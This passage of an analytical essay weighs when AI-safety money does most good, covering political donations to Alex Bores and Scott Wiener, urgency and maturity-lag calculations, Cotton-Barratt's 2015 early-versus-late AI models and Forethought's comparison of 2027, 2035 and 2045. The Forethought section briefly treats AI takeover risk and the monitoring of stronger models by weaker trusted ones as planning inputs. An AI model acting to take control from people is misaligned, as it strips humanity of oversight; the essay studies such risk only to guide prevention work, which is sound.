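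Neyman also recommended Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Wiener announced his run for Nancy Pelosi's House seat two days after Bores announced his own campaign. *Eric Neyman's Shortform* rated a first-day gift to Wiener about 75% as good as one to Bores. Pelosi hadn't yet said whether she would retire, and Neyman put the chance that she would at 60%. He still recommended giving on the first day, though he called waiting reasonable.

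A simple version of that choice shows when a premium is large enough to justify giving before the donor knows whether Pelosi will retire. Suppose a gift to Wiener is worthless if she stays. If she retires, which has a 60% chance, a later gift is worth 1 and a first-day gift 1.2. Giving at once is then worth 0.72 on average (0.6 × 1.2). Waiting is worth 0.6, plus 40% of the value of the money's next-best use, since the donor can redirect the money if she stays. If that use is worth more than 0.3, the donor should wait. If first-day gifts are worth 2 instead of 1.2, the donor should give at once as long as the next-best use is worth no more than the later gift to Wiener.

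Pelosi did retire, so the donors who waited could still give. She later endorsed Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, who conceded the day after the November election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* shows Wiener ahead 55% to 44% with 57% of the vote counted.

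Nationally, ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, a pro-regulation group funded partly by Anthropic, won their races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counts 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 candidates, with two races undecided. Many of those 48 were in safe seats, so the win rates don't show which group's money had more effect.

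It still seems possible to influence AI policy after the midterms. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that some Democrats in Congress regard the result as a mandate to restrain the industry. A federal law must still get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so hearings and subpoenas may come well before new duties for AI companies. But a donor who ignored the May argument and kept the money can still put it to good use in 2027.

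### Splitting the premium into its causes

Suppose that within a year, the chance to influence a policy closes with probability w and AI arrives with probability h. If the two are independent, a grant made a year late keeps (1 − w) × (1 − h) of its value, so

urgency premium = 1 / ((1 − w) × (1 − h))

| Arrival hazard | Premium with no political deadline | Premium with a 40% chance that the opportunity closes |
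|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.33 |

The political deadline alone multiplies the value of acting now by 1.67. AI multiplies it by a further 1.11 at a 10% annual hazard and 1.43 at a 30% hazard, and its effect exceeds the deadline's only when the hazard is above 40%. Most of the urgency is therefore political on the Metaculus forecast, with a hazard of about 9% a year, but comes from AI over most of Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% range for 2027.

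The 40% is only an illustration. A grant that is certain to lose half its value has the same premium as one with a 50% chance of losing everything, so Neyman's factor of two for early money corresponds to w = 0.5. For a single race, w is 1 once the polls close, which makes the premium infinite. But a donor who wants AI safety laws and doesn't much mind who passes them may have other candidates to fund. After Bores lost in June, such a donor could still support Wiener for another four months. So w should be the share of value lost by switching to the best remaining way of pursuing the same goal. Interest on the unspent money also lowers the premium slightly, from 1.85 to 1.73 with a 7% return.

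The formula's weakest assumption is that the two risks are independent. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), Bores argues that the opportunity to make policy will close once AI has displaced many workers and concentrated wealth. If he is right, AI's arrival often closes a political opportunity, and multiplying the two risks counts some of the danger twice. Neyman, by contrast, expects that major legislation could become possible when people are more afraid of AI, in which case rapid progress would open opportunities.

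The premium can vary a lot depending on how often the opportunity closes in the same year that AI arrives. Suppose the chance of closing is w = 0.4 and the chance of AI arriving is h = 0.3. If the opportunity always closes when AI arrives, a later grant has a 60% chance of still being useful, and the premium is 1.67. If the two never happen in the same year, the chance is 30% and the premium is 3.33. If they are independent, the premium is 2.38.

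A high premium also doesn't make a grant good. At a constant 30% hazard and with w = 0.4, a project that is usable after one year keeps 70% of its value if funded now and 29% if funded a year later. A law whose duties begin after four years keeps 24% if funded now and 10% if funded a year later. Both have a premium of 2.38, because the maturity lag reduces the value of the early and late grants by the same factor. But if the law and the project would be equally valuable if ready in time, funding the law is worth about a third as much as funding the project. The premium helps a funder decide when to make a grant, but choosing between grants still requires comparing their values.

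### Laws that start too late

Laws also have long maturity lags. Bores took up AI safety after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The RAISE Act became law 15 months later and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even this unusually successful bill will have taken more than two years to get from the start of his work to its first full year of duties.

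Audits often start later than reporting duties because someone has to set standards and train auditors first. The RAISE Act would be in force before all three of Forethought's dates (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045), but if a state law required outside audits from January 1, 2028, they would start a day after the first. If a funder gives the 2027 scenario a 30% probability, the audits have a 70% chance of starting in time. At 60%, that chance falls to 40%.

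A federal law would probably take longer. Neyman suggests that the political environment may improve with a new administration in 2029. If Congress passed a law that year and gave companies until January 2031 to comply, the duties would begin four years after the end of 2026. The table below shows the chance that they begin before AI arrives, using the average yearly chances calculated earlier for Metaculus and the expert panel.

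| Forecast | RAISE Act, January 2027 | Audits, January 2028 | Federal law, January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts | Nearly 100% | 35–65% | Less than 35–65% |
| Metaculus, AGI | Nearly 100% | 91% | 67% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | Nearly 100% | 98% | 93% |

These are upper limits on the laws' usefulness, because a duty doesn't work perfectly from its first day. A regulator needs time to read the safety plans and find the bad ones, and companies may go to court.

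A donation to Bores in October 2025 that led to the federal law in this example would have had a maturity lag of more than five years, even though the donor would have had to act quickly to meet a campaign deadline. Someone with very short timelines might feel the most urgency to donate but have the least to gain from the law.

### Candidates for junior office

Much of the value of electing a politician comes later still. Neyman estimated that having Bores in Congress would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. He thought that wise government decisions before AGI would lower the risk by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones, that Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, which he doubled because perhaps half of Bores's impact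 would come outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

The calculation has no separate term for the possibility that AGI arrives before Bores would have had an effect. To see how much that matters, assume he would have needed two years to have an effect in the House and ten years to have one in higher office, with each route worth half the total.

| Arrival hazard from January 2027 | House influence that comes in time | Higher-office influence that comes in time | Share of the whole estimate left |
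|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% a year | 81% | 35% | 58% |
| 20% a year | 64% | 11% | 37% |
| 30% a year | 49% | 3% | 26% |

At a 5% hazard, higher office still accounts for 40% of the remaining value. At a 30% hazard, it accounts for about 5%, so the donor is paying almost entirely for what Bores could do as a new member of the House. Neyman estimated that Bores, if elected, would have a 4% chance of eventually joining the cabinet and a 4% chance of becoming a senator, and neither would be likely in his first term.

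Forethought's point about state candidates applies to relatively junior national offices for the same reason. Early steps in a political career can lead to national office. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both made their names on AI in state legislatures and will enter the House in January. Someone who expects AI within three years has little reason to fund the first step of such a career.

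But a state legislator can be useful without reaching federal office. The relevant lag is the time until a politician can change something, and the rank of the office is only a rough guide to it. Bores got the RAISE Act through as a member of the state assembly, years before he could have held higher office. Will Dreher, who ran for Washington's state house, was the first serious candidate Neyman knew of to make AI the top issue on his platform. Even under short timelines, supporting a candidate like him could be worthwhile if he could pass a state law in his first session.

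### What hurrying costs

Neyman called it unfair to ask people for $7,000 on the day they first heard of Bores. He advised anyone who couldn't assess the case that day to wait, even though the donation would lose about 20% of its value. Checking first is then worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the decision by more than 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25). That isn't hard to achieve when the main estimate's interval spans a factor of ten.

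Donations to candidates are also public. Neyman's best guess was that the Trump administration rejects some job applicants for having given to Democrats, so a donation may hurt a researcher's chances of getting a federal job years later. This matters less under short timelines, because fewer years of the researcher's career remain before AI arrives.

Hurried policy can do more damage than a hurried donation. A campaign might seek a law worth 100 if it is well designed and −100 if it is bad enough to discredit later efforts. Acting now carries a 30% chance of the bad version, so the expected value is 40. Another year of preparation cuts that chance to 10% and raises the expected value to 80. With w = 0.4 and a 10% hazard, waiting is worth 43 (80 × 0.54), slightly more than acting now. At a 30% hazard, waiting is worth only 34, so the funder does better by acting now despite the greater risk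 of a bad law.

A strong push can also provoke opponents, and in the Bores race they spent more than Neyman had allowed for. His original calculation included a case in which the super PAC spent about $2 million, a quarter of what it eventually spent. *Epistemic Spot Check* had already called his 10% allowance too low. Neyman thinks Leading the Future mainly wanted to make an example of Bores, and his contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's own warning that the spending would deter other lawmakers.

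The attacks on Bores also provoked a reaction against the attackers. They brought him favourable national coverage, and his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November to 31% on the eve of the primary. After his defeat, NDTV Profit reports, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future under pressure from OpenAI employees. The group still intends to spend in the 2028 elections. A funder can't know in advance whether the attacks or the reaction against them will have the stronger effect, which is a reason to widen the range of a grant's estimated value more than to lower its average.

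Early legislation can matter even if its duties never take effect. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but the veto led Bores to make AI safety his first priority, and Wiener followed the bill with SB 53. A model that counted only duties in force would have valued SB 1047 at zero. Suppose the 2028 audit law is worth 100 if its audits begin in time, plus 20 in any case because companies prepare for it early. With a 60% chance that AI arrives first, the law's expected value is 60, compared with 40 if the model counts only the audits.

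Short timelines reduce this influence more for other legislatures than for companies. A company can change its safety plan within months of seeing a bill, but another legislature needs a year or more to copy it. Legislatures can also copy a weak law, and if Congress adopts a weak national standard that overrides state laws, it could remove stronger duties just before they are needed. Congress would have time to amend that standard if timelines are long, but may not if they are short.

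## Early or late AI: Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model

A federal law that starts in 2031 helps only if AI comes late, while detailed plans for using existing safety techniques help most if it comes early. A funder has to decide how much money to put toward each case. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt built two small models of this decision. They compare work aimed at roughly human-level AGI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. He called the 20-year cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and Forethought later compared the dates 2027, 2035 and 2045 instead.

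### Ord's case for leaving research until later

The models build on *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most research on specific risks should wait. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. Early researchers may choose the wrong risk, focus on the wrong part of a risk, or spend years on something that later tools make easy. Ord thought research on specific risks done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

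Ord thought other work was better done early, including working out which direction the field should take, building lasting skills and political influence, and recruiting people. An hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also thought some research has to start early because each step depends on the one before. He was least sure of this, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

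This advice makes sense if human-level AI is decades away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. He concluded that, as of 2014, most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. A reader replied the next day that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50. If most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, someone working now does a much larger share of the work that could help if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. Cotton-Barratt's models quantify that argument.

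### The direct-work model

The value of one more unit of work on a scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves the problem. To estimate the second factor, Cotton-Barratt used an earlier essay of his on problems of unknown difficulty. It assumes that researchers solve a problem once their total effort passes some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest power of ten. Every doubling of effort is then about equally likely to reach it. If the threshold lies between a and b, the chance of success after x units of work is

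ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

This is the logarithmic rule from the first section, and one more unit adds 1/(x × ln(b/a)).

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is 25% after 1,000 researcher-years and 50% after 10,000. One more researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points to that chance in the first case and 0.0011 in the second.

Cotton-Barratt dropped the term ln(b/a) when comparing early and late AI. The term would change the comparison by no more than a factor of two, even if the difficulty of one problem could span six powers of ten and that of the other only three. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a much wider range, a factor of 100 to 1,000, but for very different problems rather than two versions of the same one.

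He then added a factor for relevance, because present work may aim at the wrong thing. A unit of work is worth p × n / r, where p is the scenario's probability, n is the relevance of present work to it, and r is the total effort the problem will have received when AI arrives. Dividing the value for early AI by the value for late AI gives

(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

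Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI.

The factor of ten determines this result. Late AI would receive more work partly because there is more time and partly because people may give the problem more attention in a richer world. More work on an early scenario can therefore be justified than its probability alone suggests.

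### The growth model

In the direct-work model, work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Ord's main reason for starting early was that this effect can be large, so Cotton-Barratt built another model that includes it. In this model, work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, and anyone who raises the total so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%.

For example, suppose researchers have done 100 years of work on late AI and will have done 10,000 by the time it arrives. One more year of work now raises the final total to 10,100, adding 100 years instead of one. With logarithmic returns, 1% more effort adds the same chance of success whether the final total is large or small. The total r therefore cancels out, which removes the advantage of early AI. A unit of work is worth p/h, where h is the work done so far.

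The median estimate was that late AI had already received three times as much work as early AI. This makes work on early AI 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on late AI, so work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extreme models and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. The direct-work model is too favourable to early AI because it leaves out the fact that present work attracts some later work. The growth model assumes exponential growth, which no field sustains forever, so it is too favourable to late AI.

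The answer could still be much closer to the growth model's, because attracting others adds far more work than one person can do. Suppose early AI will eventually receive 20 times the work it has had so far, and present work on late AI is fully relevant. With the 2015 medians, late AI becomes the better target once a unit of work attracts about a tenth of the later work that the growth model assumes. The 20-fold figure is invented for illustration, but the result fits Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that work on late AI is useful mainly for the attention and further work it brings.

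### How far the estimates disagreed

Eight researchers estimated the probabilities after a discussion. The other inputs have only five estimates each, made without one.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early relative to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort, late relative to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
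| Effort so far, late relative to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Direct-work model, value of early relative to late | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Growth model, value of early relative to late | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The last two rows multiply all the lowest or all the highest estimates together, and probably nobody held all the estimates in either row. But Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer.

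The effort term is also easy to estimate wrongly, because the model uses the average of 1/r, not one divided by the average of r. If early AI is equally likely to have received 100 or 1,000 years of work, an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 182 years. A funder who used the average total of 550 years would undervalue the extra year by a factor of three.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work is several powers of ten more valuable than the other, so an unusually good project for one scenario is often better than a typical project for the other. He also tentatively thought that the field should pay more attention to early AI. His reason, separate from the model, was that people dislike looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted them. He admitted that people also prefer to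 focus on close and concrete dangers, which would push them towards early AI, and he only guessed that the fear of embarrassment was stronger.

### The same models with present-day inputs

A present-day version needs an earlier cut-off, because a 20-year one no longer distinguishes between the strategies funders are considering. In this illustration, early AI means AGI before 2033, and late AI means AGI from 2033 to the end of the century. The Metaculus forecast gives early and late AI roughly equal odds. The expert panel's answers imply about a 10% chance of early AI and a 70% chance of late AI, if the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until 2039. The third forecast, 80% early and 20% late, is a made-up example of someone with much shorter timelines.

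The direct-work results keep the 2015 medians for relevance and total effort. The growth model appears twice, once with the 2015 figure for past work and once with an invented figure of 0.5, meaning early AI has received twice as much work as late AI.

| Chance of early and late AI | Direct-work model | Growth model, past work as in 2015 | Growth model, past work mostly on early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
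| 10% and 70% | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 50% and 50% | 15 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 80% and 20% | 60 | 12 | 2 |

Direct work still favours early AI under every forecast, though not always for the same reason as in 2015. Early AI was then so much less likely than late AI that direct work on it came out ahead only because early AI was more neglected. At even odds, it comes out ahead without any difference in neglect, because present work is more relevant to early AI. Under the expert panel's forecast, the result still depends on neglect, and late AI would have to receive at least 4.7 times as much work as early AI.

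The probability has changed a great deal and keeps changing. The ratio rises from 0.22 to 1 on the Metaculus forecast, even though the early window has shrunk from 20 years to six. 80,000 Hours finds that every group of experts it reviews has shortened its estimates in recent years, while *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows forecasters moving to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026.

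The size of the field has changed even more. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that AI safety work cost $3.3 million in 2015. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expects the main funders to give amounts that add up to about $1.9 billion in 2026. The increase of more than 500 times is approximate because the first figure counts budgets, while the second counts grants, some of them twice.

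This growth makes an extra dollar worth much less in both scenarios. The table assumes that it raises both totals by the same factor, which leaves the comparison between the scenarios unchanged. The comparison depends more on which problem the new money went to. According to AI Impacts, nearly all the work in 2014 took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and MIRI's technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. Much of today's research studies large language models, so it is most relevant if AI comes soon. The table therefore includes a version in which past work is mostly on early AI. At even odds, this change alone reverses the growth model's answer.

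Cotton-Barratt's advice to give early AI more attention still holds for direct work. The Metaculus forecast makes the case stronger than it was in 2015, but the expert panel's forecast makes it weaker, giving 2.1 instead of 3.3. For recruitment and other work whose main effect is to attract more work, whether the advice holds also depends on how much of the field is already preparing for early AI, which nobody has measured well.

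Neither model has a term for maturity lag. This mattered little when early AI could be 20 years away, but a project that takes six years cannot help with AI that arrives before 2033. If a project takes two years and half of the probability of early AI falls within those two years, its direct-work result at even odds drops from 15 to 7.5. The large numbers in the table therefore apply only to quick projects.

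### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. Some evidence supports the logarithmic rule. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady pace while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow the same pattern.

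The rule works less well in new fields. The essay also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, but AI safety was certainly a new field in 2015.

If the chance of success grows with the square root of effort r, one more unit of effort raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/√r. With ten times as much effort, an extra unit is then worth about a third as much, instead of a tenth.

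| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-work model, 2015 medians | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Growth model, 2015 medians | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Direct-work model, even odds | 15 | 4.7 |

With square-root returns, early AI loses its advantage over late AI in the 2015 version of the direct-work model. In the growth model, late AI becomes almost five times as good a target as early AI, because 1% more effort now adds more when the final total is larger. At present-day odds, direct work on early AI is still much more valuable than direct work on late AI.

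Neglect can also be a sign that extra work has little value. Cotton-Barratt points out that a problem may include a long, predictable part that nobody can skip. If that part takes 1,000 years of work and only 500 will have been done when AI arrives early, one more year of work is worth nothing in that scenario, however few people are working on the problem. Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve has the same effect when safety is hard.

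### If one piece of work helps in both scenarios

Both models treat early and late AI as separate problems. Cotton-Barratt called this separation unrealistic and did not know which way it biased the answer. The separation also makes the inputs hard to estimate. When a reader asked whether MIRI's research counted as work on early AI, Cotton-Barratt preferred not to say which work was appropriate, but he offered possibilities such as ways of containing an AI system, studies of the designs most likely to produce AI, and good data on human values.

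If half the value of each kind of work carries over to the other scenario, the 2015 direct-work result falls from 3.3 to 1.4, and at even odds it falls from 15 to 1.8. A funder then gains little from choosing the right scenario, and the quality of the individual project matters more.

Work aimed at early AI probably carries over to late AI more than the reverse. A method of containing AI that is ready by 2030 will still exist if AI arrives in 2050, although it may not suit the systems of that time, whereas a theory that takes until 2045 is no help if AI arrives in 2030. If half the value of early work carries over to late AI and nothing carries over the other way, the 2015 growth model gives 1.16 instead of 0.66, making early AI the slightly better target even in that model. Early AI comes out ahead only if more than about a third of the value carries over, and the share will be lower for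 work that depends closely on how present AI models are built.

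## Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Cotton-Barratt's models treat preventing an AI catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in a research note that Forethought published on 22 January 2026. Preventing a catastrophe achieves less if humanity would have wasted the future anyway, and they think the chance of that depends on when AI arrives.

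Forethought compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does today, and one of the current leading American companies is almost certainly the first to do this. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

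### Two kinds of impact

Forethought separates two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI systems take control of the world from people. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future that follows if they don't, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the total as

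gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if a takeover is avoided. K runs from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. The letter b marks the values of P and K without the extra work, and x marks their values with it. The first term is the takeover impact, and the second is the trajectory impact.

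Suppose a grant raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 80% to 81%. The grant is worth 0.0021 if K is 0.21 and 0.0027 if K is 0.27, which is 29% more for the same reduction in takeover risk.

### The estimates

Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. They estimate K by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well.

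| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
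| Value of the future without takeover (K) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic about the future than Taylor, but they agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's estimates (0.27/0.21) and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's (0.068/0.044). The published ratios of 2035 to 2045 are 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's ratio should be 1.75, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14.

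Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why a middle date can be best. The danger is that one country becomes strong enough to overpower all its rivals and a few people then seize control of it. Taylor gives the United States an 85%, 55% and 35% chance of reaching that position in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, with a 22%, 10% and 7% chance of a coup if it does. China's chances of reaching it are 10%, 30% and 50%, and extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. The American part of the risk falls from 19% to 5.5% and then 2.5%, while the Chinese part rises from 5% to 15% and then 25%, so the total is lowest in 2035.

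The risk of an American coup falls partly because Taylor expects AI progress to be slower if full automation comes later. Once AI does AI research, progress can speed up through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest to improve and will probably be the first that AI takes over, so early automation could lead to a sudden jump. A slower rise gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI to work out a response. However, the years just before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of war or engineered pandemics, and a later date means more of these years.

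Forethought calls extreme concentration of power the main drawback of the 2027 scenario, but the first row accounts for little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. The first two rows alone would give ratios of only 1.04 and 1.06. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor describes the numbers as "illegible guesses". Concentration of power has some effect on those rows too. A world where 100 people hold all the power counts as a success in the first row, but a group that small is less likely to include someone with good values than a larger one.

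Taylor and MacAskill mark down 2045 for different reasons. Taylor lowers reflection the most, out of worry that AI-made ideologies will change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill lowers good values the most, because he thinks they are much less likely to have power if China gets ahead first.

All of these ratios depend on giving value only to near-best futures. If a future that avoids takeover but falls short of near-best is instead worth 0.3 on average, Taylor's values for 2027 and 2035 become 0.447 and 0.489, a ratio of 1.09, and MacAskill's ratio falls to 1.05. A funder who would be fairly satisfied with an ordinary human future can therefore almost ignore this adjustment when choosing between the two dates.

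### Researchers and funders

On these estimates, someone working to prevent takeover should aim at 2027 only if they can lower the risk there by at least 1.29 or 1.54 percentage points for every point they could lower it in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. The risk is higher in 2027, so there is more to remove, and fewer other people will have had time to help.

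Funders are in a different position because money is harder to use quickly. New organisations have to hire and train people before they can spend much, and tens of billions of dollars would be very hard to use well by the end of 2027. A later date gives organisations time to grow gradually. It also makes a long period of human-level AI labour more likely, when funders could hire as many AI workers as they could afford without recruiting each one. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

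The logarithmic rule from the first section gives a simpler version of the same argument. Forethought thinks the community's resources could keep growing by 10–25% a year, which would make them 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. One researcher's work would then lower the risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, which is well above both thresholds. A funder whose money grows as fast as everyone else's would have the same share of the total at both dates and could lower the risk by about the same amount, so 2035 is the better target.

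But a later target is better only if the funder's money grows fast enough relative to the field. If the money earns 7% a year, 2027 becomes the better target once the field grows by more than 10.5% a year on Taylor's estimates, or 13% on MacAskill's. Both figures are near the bottom of Forethought's range for the field's growth. The advice to funders therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to spend money quickly, which this calculation leaves out.

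### Work on the quality of the future

Improving the future has value only if people avoid an AI takeover. Forethought expects avoiding one to be more likely on later timelines, because more money and research will have gone into prevention. Slower progress would also leave more time for weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones. The best counterargument is that current models have a good grasp of human values because they learn from human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that grasp.

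It is less clear when the future is easiest to improve. People will understand the problems better later, since researchers began analysing some of them, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years. But people who worry about AI safety may have less influence by then. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of that access if governments took over AI development or the lead passed to China. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future focus on longer timelines, such as 2045.

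The advantage of later dates could be small. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 80% in 2027, even eliminating the risk by 2045 would make the same improvement worth only 1.25 times as much. Losing a fifth of one's influence would cancel that gain. If the chance in 2027 were 50%, the improvement could be worth up to twice as much in 2045. The case for 2045 is therefore strongest for people who think an early takeover is quite likely.

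The estimates of K matter more for choosing between the two kinds of work. With an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, raising K by 0.01 is worth 0.008. That is about four times as much as lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers (0.0021), and 18 times as much on MacAskill's (0.00044). But raising K by 0.01 may be much harder, because going from MacAskill's 0.044 to 0.054 means raising the value of the whole future by almost a quarter.

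### Adding the probabilities

Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, but a funder has to put that back in. If D is the amount by which a project lowers takeover risk and p is the probability of a scenario, aiming at 2027 is better when

D₂₀₂₇ / D₂₀₃₅ > (p₂₀₃₅ / p₂₀₂₇) × (K₂₀₃₅ / K₂₀₂₇)

Here each date stands for a range of years around it. Suppose a funder gives the 2027 scenario a 20% chance, the 2035 scenario 50%, and later dates 30%. The 2035 scenario is then 2.5 times as likely as the 2027 one. On Taylor's estimates, aiming at 2027 is better only if it lowers the risk more than 3.2 times as much as aiming at 2035 does (2.5 × 1.29). On MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 3.9 times (2.5 × 1.54).

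| Probability of 2035 relative to 2027 | Risk reduction needed in 2027 relative to 2035, Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Equally likely | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 2.5 times as likely | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Five times as likely | 6.4 | 7.7 |

The threshold depends far more on the forecast than on whether Taylor's or MacAskill's estimates are used. Someone who accepts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, in which a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arrives during 2027, might be in the top row. That person should aim at 2027 even if the work lowers the risk about a quarter less than it would in 2035.

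### Doubts and replies

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They first expected later dates to have better futures, because an early date seemed chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered how much more likely China was to lead later. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Raising Taylor's 2027 probabilities for good values and good reflection by eight percentage points each would be enough to do this. Taylor and MacAskill see their main contribution as the idea of multiplying by K, rather than the values they chose for it.

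Oscar Delaney, who commented on drafts of the note, leans slightly towards earlier dates. In *What timelines to act on*, he suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution. On the Metaculus forecast from February, that is about 2030, between Forethought's first two dates. One of his reasons is that people can change plans if AI comes later than they prepared for, but may not have time to if it comes earlier.

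Delaney also notes that the best date depends on how likely a catastrophe is overall. If a catastrophe is unlikely, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios, so preventing it means working on those. If it is very likely, people may survive mostly in late scenarios, where extra effort could do more. Two funders with the same timeline distribution could therefore reasonably choose different dates.

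Predicting what will help in 2035 is also difficult. Ord notes in *Broad timelines* (2026) that large language models did not exist nine years earlier, and that by 2035 other companies may have replaced today's leading AI companies after a market crash. Ord still thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. One reader replied that most people should focus on short timelines because it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed less. This reader was most sympathetic to Forethought's counterargument that work on the quality of the future has more leverage later, but only if a large share of all work should go to improving that quality.

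A commenter on the forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* takes the opposite view, suggesting that social pressure leads the community to neglect medium and long timelines. None of these replies includes new estimates of K or of how much risk a given amount of money could remove at each date.

### The advice to funders after 2026

Safety funding and AI labour both grew faster in 2026 than Forethought assumed, which weakens its case for sending funders towards 2035.

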